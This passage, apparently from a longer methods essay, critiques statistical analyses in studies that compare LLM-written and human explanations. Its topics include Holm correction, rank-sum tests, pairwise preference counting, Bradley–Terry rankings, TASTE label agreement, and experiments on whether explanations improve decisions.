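The blinded stage allows a fairer comparison because each physician rated human and LLM answers to the same dilemmas. The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of the ratings in brackets. The last column gives p-values corrected for the number of tests.

| Statement | Human (25 answers) | LLM (75 answers) | p | Holm-corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
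| Clearly presented | 4 (4–5) | 4 (4–4) | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| New information | 4 (3–4) | 3 (2–4) | 0.034 | 0.24 |
| Reliable for complex questions | 4 (4–5) | 4 (4–4) | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| Met expectations | 4 (3–5) | 3 (3–4) | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| Professionally written | 5 (4–5) | 4 (4–5) | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| Relevant | 5 (4–5) | 4 (4–5) | 0.081 | 0.25 |
| Saved time | 4 (3–4) | 4 (2–4) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Appropriate length | 4 (2–4) | 4 (2–4) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

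Three differences have p-values below 0.05, and all three favor the human answers. But if there were no real differences, eight independent tests would still have a 34% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

The Holm correction limits that chance to 5%. *MultipleTesting.com*, which describes an online tool for such corrections, presents it as a series of multiplications:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
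2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.010 × 8 = 0.08.
3. If the result is below 0.05, count that test as significant and multiply the next p-value by one less, here 7.
4. Stop at the first result that is not below 0.05. No later test counts as significant.

The procedure stops at the first step, so none of the three differences is statistically significant after correction. The values in the last column of the table come from continuing the multiplications and replacing any result lower than the one before it with that earlier result.

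The shrinking multiplier still keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Suppose five of the eight statements have no real difference. When the procedure reaches the first of these five, it has passed at most three others, so the multiplier is still at least 5. A false alarm therefore requires one of the five p-values to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, and the chance of that is at most 5 × 0.01 = 5%. The same reasoning works for any number of statements, whether or not the tests are independent.

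The older Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the full number of tests, so it can never yield more significant results than Holm's. In the mortgage study, the p-values were 0.005, 0.006 and 0.026. All three remain significant under the Holm correction, which leaves the largest unchanged, but Bonferroni raises it to 0.078. Neither method corrects for clustering.

The physicians may have seen a difference even though the results failed the Holm correction. If the eight tests were independent and there were no real differences, three or more p-values below 0.05 would occur in only about 0.6% of studies. However, the same person gives all eight ratings of an answer, and a good general impression can raise them all. The overall score, which needs only one test, gave p = 0.10.

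### When to correct

A correction for multiple tests is appropriate when any one of several results would be enough to support the claim. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US regulator's guidance for drug trials, gives the example of a burn treatment that would count as effective if it closed wounds faster or reduced scarring. If a drug has to succeed on every outcome, no correction is needed, because each extra test makes success harder. For example, with 80% power on each of two independent outcomes, the chance of succeeding on both is 64%. The FDA also requires no correction for exploratory outcomes, since researchers generally don't base conclusions on them.

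Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that researchers correct too often. Running eight tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm, but each test still has a 5% error rate. Researchers therefore need a correction if they claim that the answers differ on at least one statement, but not if they make a separate claim about each statement. On this view, p = 0.010 is acceptable evidence that the human answers were clearer.

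That would be reasonable if clarity had been the question from the start. But readers usually hear most about the significant criteria, and the lowest of eight p-values is often low by chance. The paper's discussion section first concludes from the table that physicians found the human answers more reliable, more informative and clearer, and later that these answers did not achieve significantly higher satisfaction.

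Naming the main criterion in advance prevents this. Ben Shitrit and colleagues named overall quality and usefulness as their main outcome for comparing the two stages, while other teams have named one for comparing the answers themselves. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* made accuracy the main one of its five criteria, and *Artificial Intelligence as a Support Tool for Preoperative Patient Education in Anesthesiology* used an overall score as its main criterion. Accuracy is the better choice where mistakes are dangerous, because an overall score leaves each rater to decide how much a mistake matters. Researchers who can't settle on one criterion can name a few and correct their p-values for the number named. *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment on whether labels affect ratings of short stories, preregistered four main outcomes with a Bonferroni correction.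 None showed a significant effect, with or without the correction.

Planning the analysis in advance also settles which tests to count. The physicians' study compared LLM answers with human ones, and the first stage with the second. It made each comparison for the three LLMs together and for each one separately, which gives eight comparisons. With eight statements, that makes 64 tests, and multiplying the p-value of 0.010 by 64 gives 0.64.

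### Equal medians and a significant difference

For reliability, the human and LLM answers have the same median, 4, and yet p = 0.042. This is possible because the rank-sum test doesn't compare medians but, as with the film ratings, checks which side's ratings are more often higher. These invented counts match the published medians and ranges:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
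| Human (25 answers) | 2 | 13 | 10 | 4 | 4.32 |
| LLM (75 answers) | 13 | 47 | 15 | 4 | 4.03 |

When each human rating is paired with each LLM rating, the human rating is higher in 41% of the 1,875 pairs, lower in 17% and tied in 42%. The test gives p ≈ 0.04. Most ratings in both rows are 4s, so both medians are 4, but the human answers have twice the share of 5s and less than half the share of 3s.

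The paper reports that the human answers had significantly higher median scores for reliability, new information and clarity, but of these three, only the median for new information was higher. The medians for relevance and professional writing differ by a full point, but those differences are not statistically significant. On a five-point scale, a median often stays the same when many ratings change, then jumps a full point when one more does. If three of the 13 human 4s in the example became 5s, the median would rise to 5. Means or full counts would have described these differences better.

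Ben Shitrit and colleagues list the signed-rank test for these comparisons in their methods section but the rank-sum test in their table notes. The group sizes of 25 and 75 fit the rank-sum test, which ignores that the human and LLM answers addressed the same dilemmas. The study of template and LLM explanations has the same problem. An analyst could instead average the three LLM ratings for each dilemma and subtract the result from the human rating, giving 25 paired differences. The data are published, so readers can do this themselves.

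### Satisfaction and the quality of citations

The study also compared the ratings with a more objective measure, the quality of the citations. A researcher who did not know where the answers came from checked whether each cited source existed, whether its details were correct and whether it was relevant to the case. Every source in the human and OpenEvidence answers existed, but 65% of o1's did not. If that figure covers both stages, about 287 of the 298 nonexistent sources came from o1. Yet the physicians' satisfaction with the LLM answers correlated only weakly and inconsistently with citation quality.

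Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily. That doesn't fit the blinded stage well, because the physicians didn't know which answers were automated. A simpler explanation is that the physicians didn't look up the sources, and none of the eight statements mentioned citations.

The correlations are also imprecise. With 75 answers per stage, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.23, even without clustering, and there was little variation to explain because so many ratings were 4s. The paper also reports no correlation between physicians' satisfaction and their resistance to change, measured by questionnaire. With only five physicians, the p-values of 0.25 and 0.11 correspond to correlations of about 0.63 and 0.79, positive or negative. Those would be strong correlations, but the study was far too small to show whether they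 are real.

Citations are a limited proxy for medical quality. A physician cannot check advice against an invented source, but the advice may still be right, and a real source can accompany a wrong recommendation. The relevance scores cover only sources that exist, so o1's invented sources did not lower them. The study collected no data on whether the answers were medically correct.

It therefore shows that satisfied physicians can miss invented sources, but not that they would miss bad advice. In the first X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated inaccurate advice one point lower than accurate advice, and other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. Ratings can therefore reflect some medical errors, especially when the raters are specialists. Looking sources up is an easier way to find invented ones, and it doesn't require a physician.

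## Legal scholars choose between two explanations instead of scoring them

The physicians who were satisfied with answers full of invented sources had probably not looked the sources up, but the raters in an early study of legal explanations had to. In *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)*, Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to explain 42 terms from US federal statutes to readers with legal training. One term was "navigation equipment", from a law on shipping. The baseline prompt contained the term, the provision it comes from and instructions. The augmented prompt also contained sentences from court decisions that define or discuss the term. GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence explanation and a roughly ten-sentence explanation from each prompt, which gave 84 pairs of baseline and augmented explanations.

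Two legal scholars, both co-authors of the paper, compared the explanations in random order on five criteria: factuality, clarity, relevance, information richness and "on-pointedness" (staying focused on the term). For each criterion, they marked which explanation was clearly better, or that neither was. They tended to prefer the augmented explanations on every criterion, and more strongly when the explanations were long. They chose the baseline more often on clarity than on any other criterion, and never on factuality.

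Savelka and colleagues conclude that the case law "significantly enhanced" the explanations, but they report no significance test. The scholars never preferred the baseline for factuality, so a sign test would need only six preferences for the augmented explanations to give a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. The test should count terms rather than pairs, because the same scholar judged the short and the long explanation of each term. A significant result would apply to other terms but not to other scholars. The two scholars judged different terms, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed.

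The case law in the augmented prompt came from a hand-sorted collection rather than a search system. Researchers had already sorted 26,959 sentences, and GPT-4 received only the 1,853 they considered most valuable. The study therefore shows what GPT-4 can do with nearly ideal search results. The number of sentences per term ranged from 402 for "fermented liquor" to none for "leadership role in an organization". For the latter, the two prompts contained practically the same information. Comparing terms with many and few sentences would have helped to check whether the case law caused the improvement.

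### Looking up the cases

The baseline explanations cited cases by name, volume, page, court and year, and seemed excellent on a first reading. Most of the citations were real, but the scholars could not find several of the cases, and GPT-4 had often made up what the real ones contained. Some cases had nothing to do with the term. The scholars found no invented or misrepresented cases in the augmented explanations.

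A study can ask experts to rate an explanation's factuality after reading it, to measure how convincing it is, and again after looking up the sources, to measure how well they support it. Any drop in the rating would show how far the explanation misleads an expert who doesn't check.

Savelka and colleagues collected only one set of preferences, and they don't say whether the scholars judged clarity and relevance before or after checking the citations. A scholar who has just found an invented case may judge the explanation more harshly on everything else. The scholars gave no reasons for preferring the augmented explanations on relevance, so this effect may explain part of that preference.

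Checking citations also misses some errors. One augmented explanation relied on a dissenting opinion, and another on a very old decision that had since been overturned. Others cited cases that discussed the right term but in a different law. All these cases existed and contained what GPT-4 attributed to them, yet a lawyer who relied on them could be badly wrong. Raters need instructions to check that a case both exists and still counts as law.

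Finding no invented cases across 42 terms also doesn't show that the problem is gone. If GPT-4 invented a case for 7% of terms, it would still have about a 5% chance of inventing none in 42.

### What a choice leaves out

Asking experts to choose avoids some of the problems that arise when raters use a scale differently. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) gives the example of two raters with a 100-point scale, one of whom uses only 0 to 10 and the other only 90 to 100. Subtracting each rater's score for one explanation from their score for the other removes this difference, but it doesn't help when one rater spreads scores more widely than another. Suppose one expert gives the new explanation a 5 and the old one a 2, while two others, who rarely stray from 3 and 4, each give the new one a 3 and the old one a 4. The mean difference favors the new explanation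 by 0.33 points, although two of the three experts prefer the old one.

Counting choices gives each expert one vote. The first expert may have given a 2 because the old explanation contained a serious error, but the count doesn't record that. This missing information matters most when a system is usually a little better and occasionally much worse. A new prompt that makes nine explanations out of ten slightly clearer and adds an invented case to the tenth could win 90% of the choices. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky raise the same objection to pairwise choices, because people may reject a system that wins most comparisons if it sometimes fails catastrophically.

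Katoch and colleagues point out that a choice also can't show that both texts are bad. When a legal scholar marked neither explanation as better on relevance, both may have been excellent or both useless. Asking for both a choice and scores, as the mortgage study did, solves this problem with little extra work. Katoch and colleagues combine the two kinds of data in one model, where a single underlying quality for each system affects both its scores and its chance of winning a comparison.

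### Counting "no difference" answers

If experts may decline to choose, the analyst has to decide what to do with those answers. Suppose experts test two changes to a system on 42 terms each. With change A, the new explanation is better for 20 terms and worse for 10, and the experts see no difference for 12. With change B, it is better for 6 and worse for 1, with no difference for 35. The table shows the new system's share of wins under three methods:

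| "No difference" answers | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 67% | 86% |
| Split equally between the systems | 62% | 56% |
| Modelled as small differences | 63% | 68% |

Change B looks better if the analyst drops or models these answers, and change A looks better if the analyst splits them.

Splitting also distorts a significance test. For change A, it gives the new system 26 of 42 votes, and a sign test on those votes gives p = 0.16. The ordinary sign test uses only the 20 wins and 10 losses and gives p = 0.10. The first test treats the 12 split answers as 12 more coin tosses, although each system is certain to get exactly six votes from them.

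The model in the last row resembles the ordered-probit model for ratings. It assumes that the unseen differences in quality between the new and old explanations follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation 1, and that experts see no difference when the gap is smaller than some threshold c. Then

share better = Φ(β − c)  and  share worse = Φ(−β − c)

For change A, the shares are 47.6% and 23.8%, which give β = 0.33 and c = 0.39. The new explanation would be at least marginally better for Φ(0.33) = 63% of terms. For change B, β = 0.46 and c = 1.52.

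This doesn't make B the larger improvement, because each β is in units of that change's own spread. If experts need the same real difference before they name a winner, a threshold of 1.52 instead of 0.39 means that B's differences are about a quarter as spread out as A's. On a common scale, A's average improvement would then be almost three times B's. A is the better choice for a developer who wants the largest average gain, and B is better for one who mainly wants to avoid making explanations worse. Either developer can make this choice from the three counts, but not from a win rate alone.

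The same problem arises in Small and colleagues' study of hospital summaries. When physicians compared the summaries for invented facts, they favored the physician-written one in 52 comparisons and the LLM-written one in 19, and saw no difference in 129. The physician-written summaries won 73% of the comparisons if analysts drop the 129 ties, and 58% if they divide the ties equally between the two sides.

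### How averaged ratings can reverse a preference

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mainly criticize averaging ratings. They prove that it can put two systems in the wrong order because of rounding, even if a rater sees all steps of the scale as equal. Suppose a rater judges quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds it up to a whole-number rating. If every explanation from system X has a quality of 3.9, all of them get a 4. If half of system Y's explanations have a quality of 3.1 and half 4.1, they get 4s and 5s. System X has the higher average quality, 3.9 to 3.6, but Y has the higher average rating, 4.5 to 4.0.

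In general, the average rating equals the average quality plus the average amount added by rounding. The worse system gets the higher average rating when rounding adds more to it than to the better system, and the extra amount exceeds the difference in quality. Since rounding adds less than one point, this can happen only if the systems are less than a point apart in quality. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that such differences are common because most new systems are small improvements, and collecting more ratings would not correct the error.

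The proof is sound, but rounding rarely matters much in practice. System X is an extreme case because all its explanations have the same quality. If quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a point, rounding changes the difference between two averages by less than 0.005 points, as long as few explanations are near the ends of the scale. The ends cause larger errors, as the film ratings showed.

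Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested ratings in practice, with stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. They expected readers to have five preferences, such as for larger models over smaller ones. Averages of five-point ratings recovered only two of the five and put human stories significantly below those of the largest model. A different method recovered all five. Raters read examples from two systems and estimated the probability that they would prefer one system to the other, so each rater decided how to weigh good stories against bad ones. The experiment doesn't show whether rounding caused the ratings to fail, and the five preferences treated as correct were assumptions based on earlier research.

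### Two-sided scales and rankings

Unlike a simple choice, a two-sided scale records the rough size of a preference as well as its direction. In the comparison of hospital summaries, physicians could rate either summary "slightly" or "significantly" better. They found fewer invented facts in the physician-written summary in 52 comparisons, but rated it only "slightly better" in 43 of those.

This scale also suits the signed-rank test better than two separate ratings do, because raters report the difference themselves and nobody has to subtract category numbers. The test requires only that "significantly better" be a larger difference than "slightly better". Small and colleagues coded the answers as −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. Coding the extremes as −50 and 50 would have changed the means but not the ranks. The scale still can't show that both summaries are bad.

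*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal et al., 2026) used a similar scale with 166 online shoppers. Each shopper compared two kinds of explanation of why a computer had classified a product review as fake or genuine. One kind highlighted words in the review, and the other was a short text by ChatGPT. Answers ran from −2 (highlighting "much better") to +2 (text "much better"), with 0 for "about the same". On average, shoppers favored the text on all six criteria, with scores from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction.

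Naveed and colleagues treated the 996 comparisons as independent, although each shopper judged six reviews and everyone saw the same six. The result for satisfaction holds even under the extreme assumption that the six reviews were the only independent observations. The t-value would fall from the published 40.2 to about 3.1, with a p-value of about 0.03. However, satisfaction and understandability had an estimated correlation of 0.99, so the shoppers were mostly expressing one general preference, and the six criteria do not provide six separate findings.

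That preference doesn't show which explanation describes the classifier better. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes explanations that seem plausible, those that faithfully reflect what a model computed, and those that help people achieve a goal. The shoppers could judge plausibility but had no way to check faithfulness. The two kinds of explanation also came from different classifiers. Naveed and colleagues designed the ChatGPT texts to match how people reason about reviews, not to reproduce a classifier's internal logic.

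Researchers with three versions of an explanation can ask experts to rank them. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers ranked research proposals this way, with ties allowed. Ranking three texts gives three pairwise comparisons from three readings, whereas judging each pair separately would take six. The comparisons are not independent, because an expert who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

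The Friedman test extends the sign test to such rankings. Suppose an expert ranks three versions for each of 12 items. If the versions were equally good, the ranks of each would add up to about 24. With n items, k versions and rank sums R, the test statistic is

12/(n × k × (k + 1)) × (sum of R²) − 3 × n × (k + 1)

For rank sums of 18, 24 and 30, the test statistic is 1,800/12 − 144 = 6, and p is about 0.05. A significant result indicates that the versions differ, but finding out which ones takes further comparisons.

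### Researchers choose between research ideas

In the largest of these studies, *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared research proposals rather than explanations. They made more than 6,000 blind comparisons of proposals from 24 AI systems. For each of five criteria, they could answer "A Wins", "B Wins", "Tie" or "Both Bad".

Chen and colleagues turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a strength s and assumes that

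P(system i beats system j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

They then converted the strengths to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead normally means odds of 10 to 1. GPT-5.1 came first for overall quality with 1,294 points, and a research agent built on DeepSeek V3.2 came second with 1,277. By the usual conversion, GPT-5.1 would win only about 52% of comparisons between the two. Confirming such a small lead would take roughly 4,200 direct comparisons, according to the formula given earlier for choices.

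The model counts "Tie" and "Both Bad" as half a win for each side. Chen and colleagues also tried counting "Both Bad" as a loss for both proposals against an imaginary acceptable one, and the ranking barely changed. On average, the scholars chose "Both Bad" in only 0.4% of comparisons involving a top-six system and 4.5% of those involving a bottom-six system. The option is still useful because a ranking alone can't show whether the best system is any good.

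When two experts judged the same proposals, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. About 11% of the answers were ties. If ties were equally common in the comparisons judged by two experts, the experts must have chosen opposite sides in at least a fifth of those comparisons, which would limit alpha to about 0.4.

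The experts judged novelty from the supplied literature and their own knowledge, without consulting other papers, so an idea that someone had already published could win on novelty. Similarly, an invented case could make a legal explanation look well supported to an expert who only reads it.

### What the 77% in TASTE means

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to measure how well AI models judge safety research. It consists of 92 pairs of AI-written proposals, each with a label for the better one. They estimate that experienced researchers would match the labels 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%.

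Both the labels and the 77% come from scores:

1. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, first alone and then in two teams of two, who discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
2. A pair of proposals qualified if one researcher had scored both with strong confidence and at least two points apart. That researcher's higher score determined the label. To keep a few proposals from dominating, no proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.
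3. To check a label, Baig and colleagues used scores from the team that had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. For proposals on different questions, they drew one of that team's two scores at random for each proposal and compared them. For proposals on the same question, they compared each team member's own two scores.

The labels matched in 77.4% of cases, based on the 85 pairs left after excluding seven ties. For 74 of the 92 pairs, this figure estimates how often the label would agree with two people who each score one proposal. If one of them is stricter than the other, their scores can put the proposals in the wrong order even when both people would prefer the same one. Using only researchers who had scored both proposals gives 83%, but this covers just 50 pairs. Baig and colleagues also removed some pairs to keep any proposal from appearing too often, and removing different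 pairs gave between 70% and 82%.

The 77% applies only to pairs on which one expert was confident and saw a large difference. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68% when the first researcher was strongly confident, but on only 49% across all confidence levels, so discussion alone did not help. Baig and colleagues tested their filters on the same scores that produced the 77%, so that figure may be somewhat too high. Experts who compare an old and a new version of one explanation will often see a smaller difference and may agree much less.

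A model could match more than 77% of the labels, because the scores used to check the labels also contain errors. If the labels and these scores were equally reliable and their errors independent, each would be right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. A perfect judge would then match about 87% of the labels.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. But in 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A second reader can catch such mistakes, but only one scholar read each pair in the legal study, so a misreading would have entered the results uncorrected.

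## Highly rated explanations tested on decisions

Expert ratings of an explanation are opinions, even when all the experts agree. An explanation can be clear, relevant and well written without helping a loan officer notice when a system has made a bad decision. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give people a task, show the explanation to only some of them and compare the results.

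Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, did this with 320 people recruited online. Each participant made 20 decisions about either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. For each decision, they saw facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw GPT-4o's explanation of its prediction, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The two topics and four versions made eight conditions of 40 people each.

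The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = 0.44). The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation among people within them, and chance alone would produce a value near 1. Marusich and colleagues averaged each person's 20 decisions before the test, so each person counted as one data point.

The explanations did change how often people followed the AI (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = 0.03). In pairwise comparisons corrected for multiple testing, people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (t = 2.83, p = 0.03). The effect of the persuasive version was nearly significant (t = 2.34, p just under 0.09), and the extremely persuasive version had no significant effect. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people may have found the extreme version unconvincing. But because the groups were the same size, the published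 F and t values imply that the neutral and extreme groups differed by at most 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

### Following the AI when it is wrong

People can follow an AI more often without making better decisions. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people follow it in a share *r* of the cases where it is right and *w* of those where it is wrong, then with two possible answers

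accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Suppose *a* is 0.7 and an explanation raises *r* by 3 percentage points and *w* by 7. The gain is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points and the loss is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, so accuracy stays the same.

Something like this may have happened. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. But if reliance on both had risen by 5 points, accuracy would have improved by 2 points, which the experiment was too small to detect. With 80 people per version making 20 decisions each, it had 80% power only for differences of about 4.5 points or more. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

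The evidence that persuasive explanations do harm is also weak. About 31% of people who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw a persuasive one (p ≈ 0.13 with the groups combined this way). People did take significantly longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, which matters if they have to work quickly.

### High scores from language models

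Marusich and colleagues analyzed decisions, not ratings, so their experiment can't show whether better-rated explanations help more. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) started from a kind of explanation that had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 in their earlier study, *From XAI to Stories* (2026). A machine-learning model forecasts a French household's electricity use for the coming week, SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to the forecast, and an LLM turns the numbers into a few bullet points for a layperson.

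Both the quality scores and the decisions came from LLMs. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored the explanations in the earlier study. In the new one, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote fresh explanations and then did the tasks themselves, standing in for non-expert readers. They made 2,730 judgments in five experiments, all based on the same 60 weeks. In four of these, the question was simply whether the explanation made correct answers more likely:

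| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.83 (0.47 to 1.48) |
| The same task, run again | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.25 (0.69 to 2.27) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 (0.79 to 2.37) |
| Estimate the error of a new forecast after five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 (0.75 to 4.61) |

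An odds ratio above 1 favors the explanation. The second interval is calculated from the published standard error. In the first task, the interval is compatible with anything from a drop in accuracy of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 6, so it doesn't prove that the explanation had no effect. The direction is also uncertain, because it reversed in the second run of the task. The small difference in the first run came from unreadable answers, which counted as wrong and were more common when the LLM had an explanation. With those answers excluded, accuracy was 46.7% without the explanation and 46.5% with it.

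Lukassen and colleagues write in their abstract that the explanations "do not improve task accuracy on any of the five tasks", but their analysis supports a weaker claim. They treated odds ratios from 0.84 to 1.20 as practically no effect, and would have accepted equivalence if 95% of the probability had fallen in that range. In the second run, only 35% did. A rough pooling of the four rows gives an odds ratio of about 1.2, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.6, so the explanations may have helped slightly, although the rows are not really independent.

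The first task was also a poor test. The LLM had to choose between four sizes of error, and "medium" was right in 29 of the 60 weeks. Always choosing "medium" would have been correct 48% of the time, more often than the LLMs were in any condition of either run. (The instructions told them not to default to a safe middle answer.) How far a forecast misses may depend mostly on events not shown in the inputs, such as a family going on vacation. If so, even a perfect explanation could not have helped. Before running such a test, researchers should check that someone with all the relevant information would do clearly better than someone without it.

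Still, the task does bear on one quality score, "helpfulness", which the earlier study defined as whether users could judge a forecast's accuracy from the explanation. Lukassen and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged 4.78 on it. An LLM judge could give that score because the text mentioned the model's typical error. But when LLMs had to judge the accuracy of particular forecasts, the explanations gave them no clear advantage over the raw numbers.

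Quality scores may still predict usefulness, because every explanation in the experiment came from the two best-scoring models. The earlier study also included explanations by Llama-3, a small model, which averaged 3.90 compared with 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1's. Testing explanations from both models on the same task would show whether the higher-scoring ones help more.

### An explanation of the wrong week

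The second run of the error task had a third condition, which Lukassen and colleagues call a placebo, in which the LLM read an explanation of a different week's forecast. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 45.8% with the placebo and 47.9% with the matching explanation. The LLMs also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the matching explanation.

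They conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. The tests only partly support this. The right explanation raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), the wrong one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12), which does not make them equal. The averages also hide a disagreement between the two LLMs:

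| Average confidence | No explanation | Wrong week | Right week |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.71 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.00 |

DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose mainly when the explanation matched the forecast, while GPT-4o's rose only when the two didn't match. Both patterns conflict with the claim that the explanation's content makes no difference, but two LLMs are too few to show what a typical LLM would do, let alone a typical person.

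The placebo was a real explanation of the same forecasting model, and parts of such explanations, like the model's typical error, are true of every week. A stricter control would use text of the same length with no information about the model. Researchers could also have raters score that text, to find out how much of a high score is due to fluent writing. Lukassen and colleagues cite work by Shymanski and colleagues in which users found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

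### Unusual inputs

The last experiment produced the clearest effect, which was harmful. Lukassen and colleagues altered the inputs so that the household seemed to have used less than a third of its usual electricity in winter, or almost twice the usual amount in summer. The forecasting model still produced a forecast, and an LLM explained it. The LLMs doing the task then judged whether each forecast was reliable. They flagged 30% of the forecasts from altered inputs as unreliable when they had no explanation, but only 15% when they had one.

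The explanations described the altered numbers as if they made sense, which may reassure a reader who is already unsure about a forecast. The size of the effect depended heavily on which LLM read the forecasts. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33 of 60 altered forecasts without an explanation and 35 of 120 with one, while GPT-4o flagged 3 of 60 and 1 of 120. Because GPT-4o missed nearly all of them in both conditions, almost all the evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1.

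The explanations also made the LLMs more willing to trust forecasts from normal inputs, which raised correct answers on those inputs from 95.0% to 98.3%. If fewer than about 18% of weeks were unusual, the explanations would therefore raise overall accuracy while halving the number of failures caught. Reporting only overall accuracy would make this look like an improvement, but a company that relied on the LLM to catch broken forecasts would be worse off. As with ratings, each kind of error in task results needs to be counted separately.

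### When model judges and clinicians disagree

Lukassen and colleagues expect the gap between quality and usefulness to be larger with human readers, who may be more easily impressed by fluent text. Their data can't confirm this, because LLMs and people can respond differently to the same change. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*. They used LLMs to write short fictional cases of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, like those clinicians use in training. The simple prompt gave only background facts, such as the patient's age, occupation and type of trauma. The full prompt added synthetic statements of the kind patients make about themselves, and a diagram of how the patient's thoughts, memories and habits keep the disorder going.

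On a 1–3 scale for clarity, an LLM judge scored the full version almost the same as the simple one, 0.015 points lower on average, but a panel of 100 clinicians scored it 1.09 points higher, more than half the scale's range. Two medical experts who rated 330 of the cases also found the full version clearer, by 0.81 standard deviations of the paired differences.

Using several LLM judges would not have revealed the problem. Oren and colleagues had three LLMs rate the cases from the simple prompt. Their chance-corrected agreement on clarity was 0.99, but it fell to 0.75 when the two experts' ratings were included.

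The clinicians' clarity ratings may also reflect who they thought had written the text. They attributed 78% of the simple cases to an AI, but only 15% of the full ones. If they mark down text they believe is AI-written, part of the 1.09 points reflects that belief. A developer whose readers are clinicians would still want to know that they react this way.

LLM judges did much better when they had something specific to look for. In 150 of the cases, two clinicians and two LLMs checked which of 20 possible causal links were present, for example whether a patient's habits made the sense of threat worse. Agreement between a clinician and an LLM averaged 0.67, compared with 0.63 between the two clinicians. An LLM may therefore be a reasonable substitute for an expert in checking whether an explanation contains a particular reason, but a poor one in judging whether people find it clear.

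### Guidance that helped novice tutors

Explanations can also improve what people do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 conversations between math tutors and pupils, including replies by expert teachers, and asked it to describe how the experts decide what to say. GPT-4o produced an eight-step guide. People without math tutoring experience then read this guide, one of three others or no guide, and wrote replies to pupils' mistakes. One of the other guides came from interviews in which expert tutors had described their own thinking.

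GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and Cho and colleagues compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake. Novices scored 0.84 points below the experts without a guide, 0.43 below with the experts' own guide, and 0.09 above with the LLM's guide. The difference between the two guides was 0.52 points (p < 0.01). These scores are better evidence than a rating of the guides would be, because they depend on what people wrote after reading the guides.

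But the outcome was itself a rating by an LLM, GPT-4o. Cho and colleagues compared its ratings with those of eight people with tutoring experience, who scored 40 replies. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the people's average scores was 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness, so agreement was weaker on usefulness, the criterion closer to learning.

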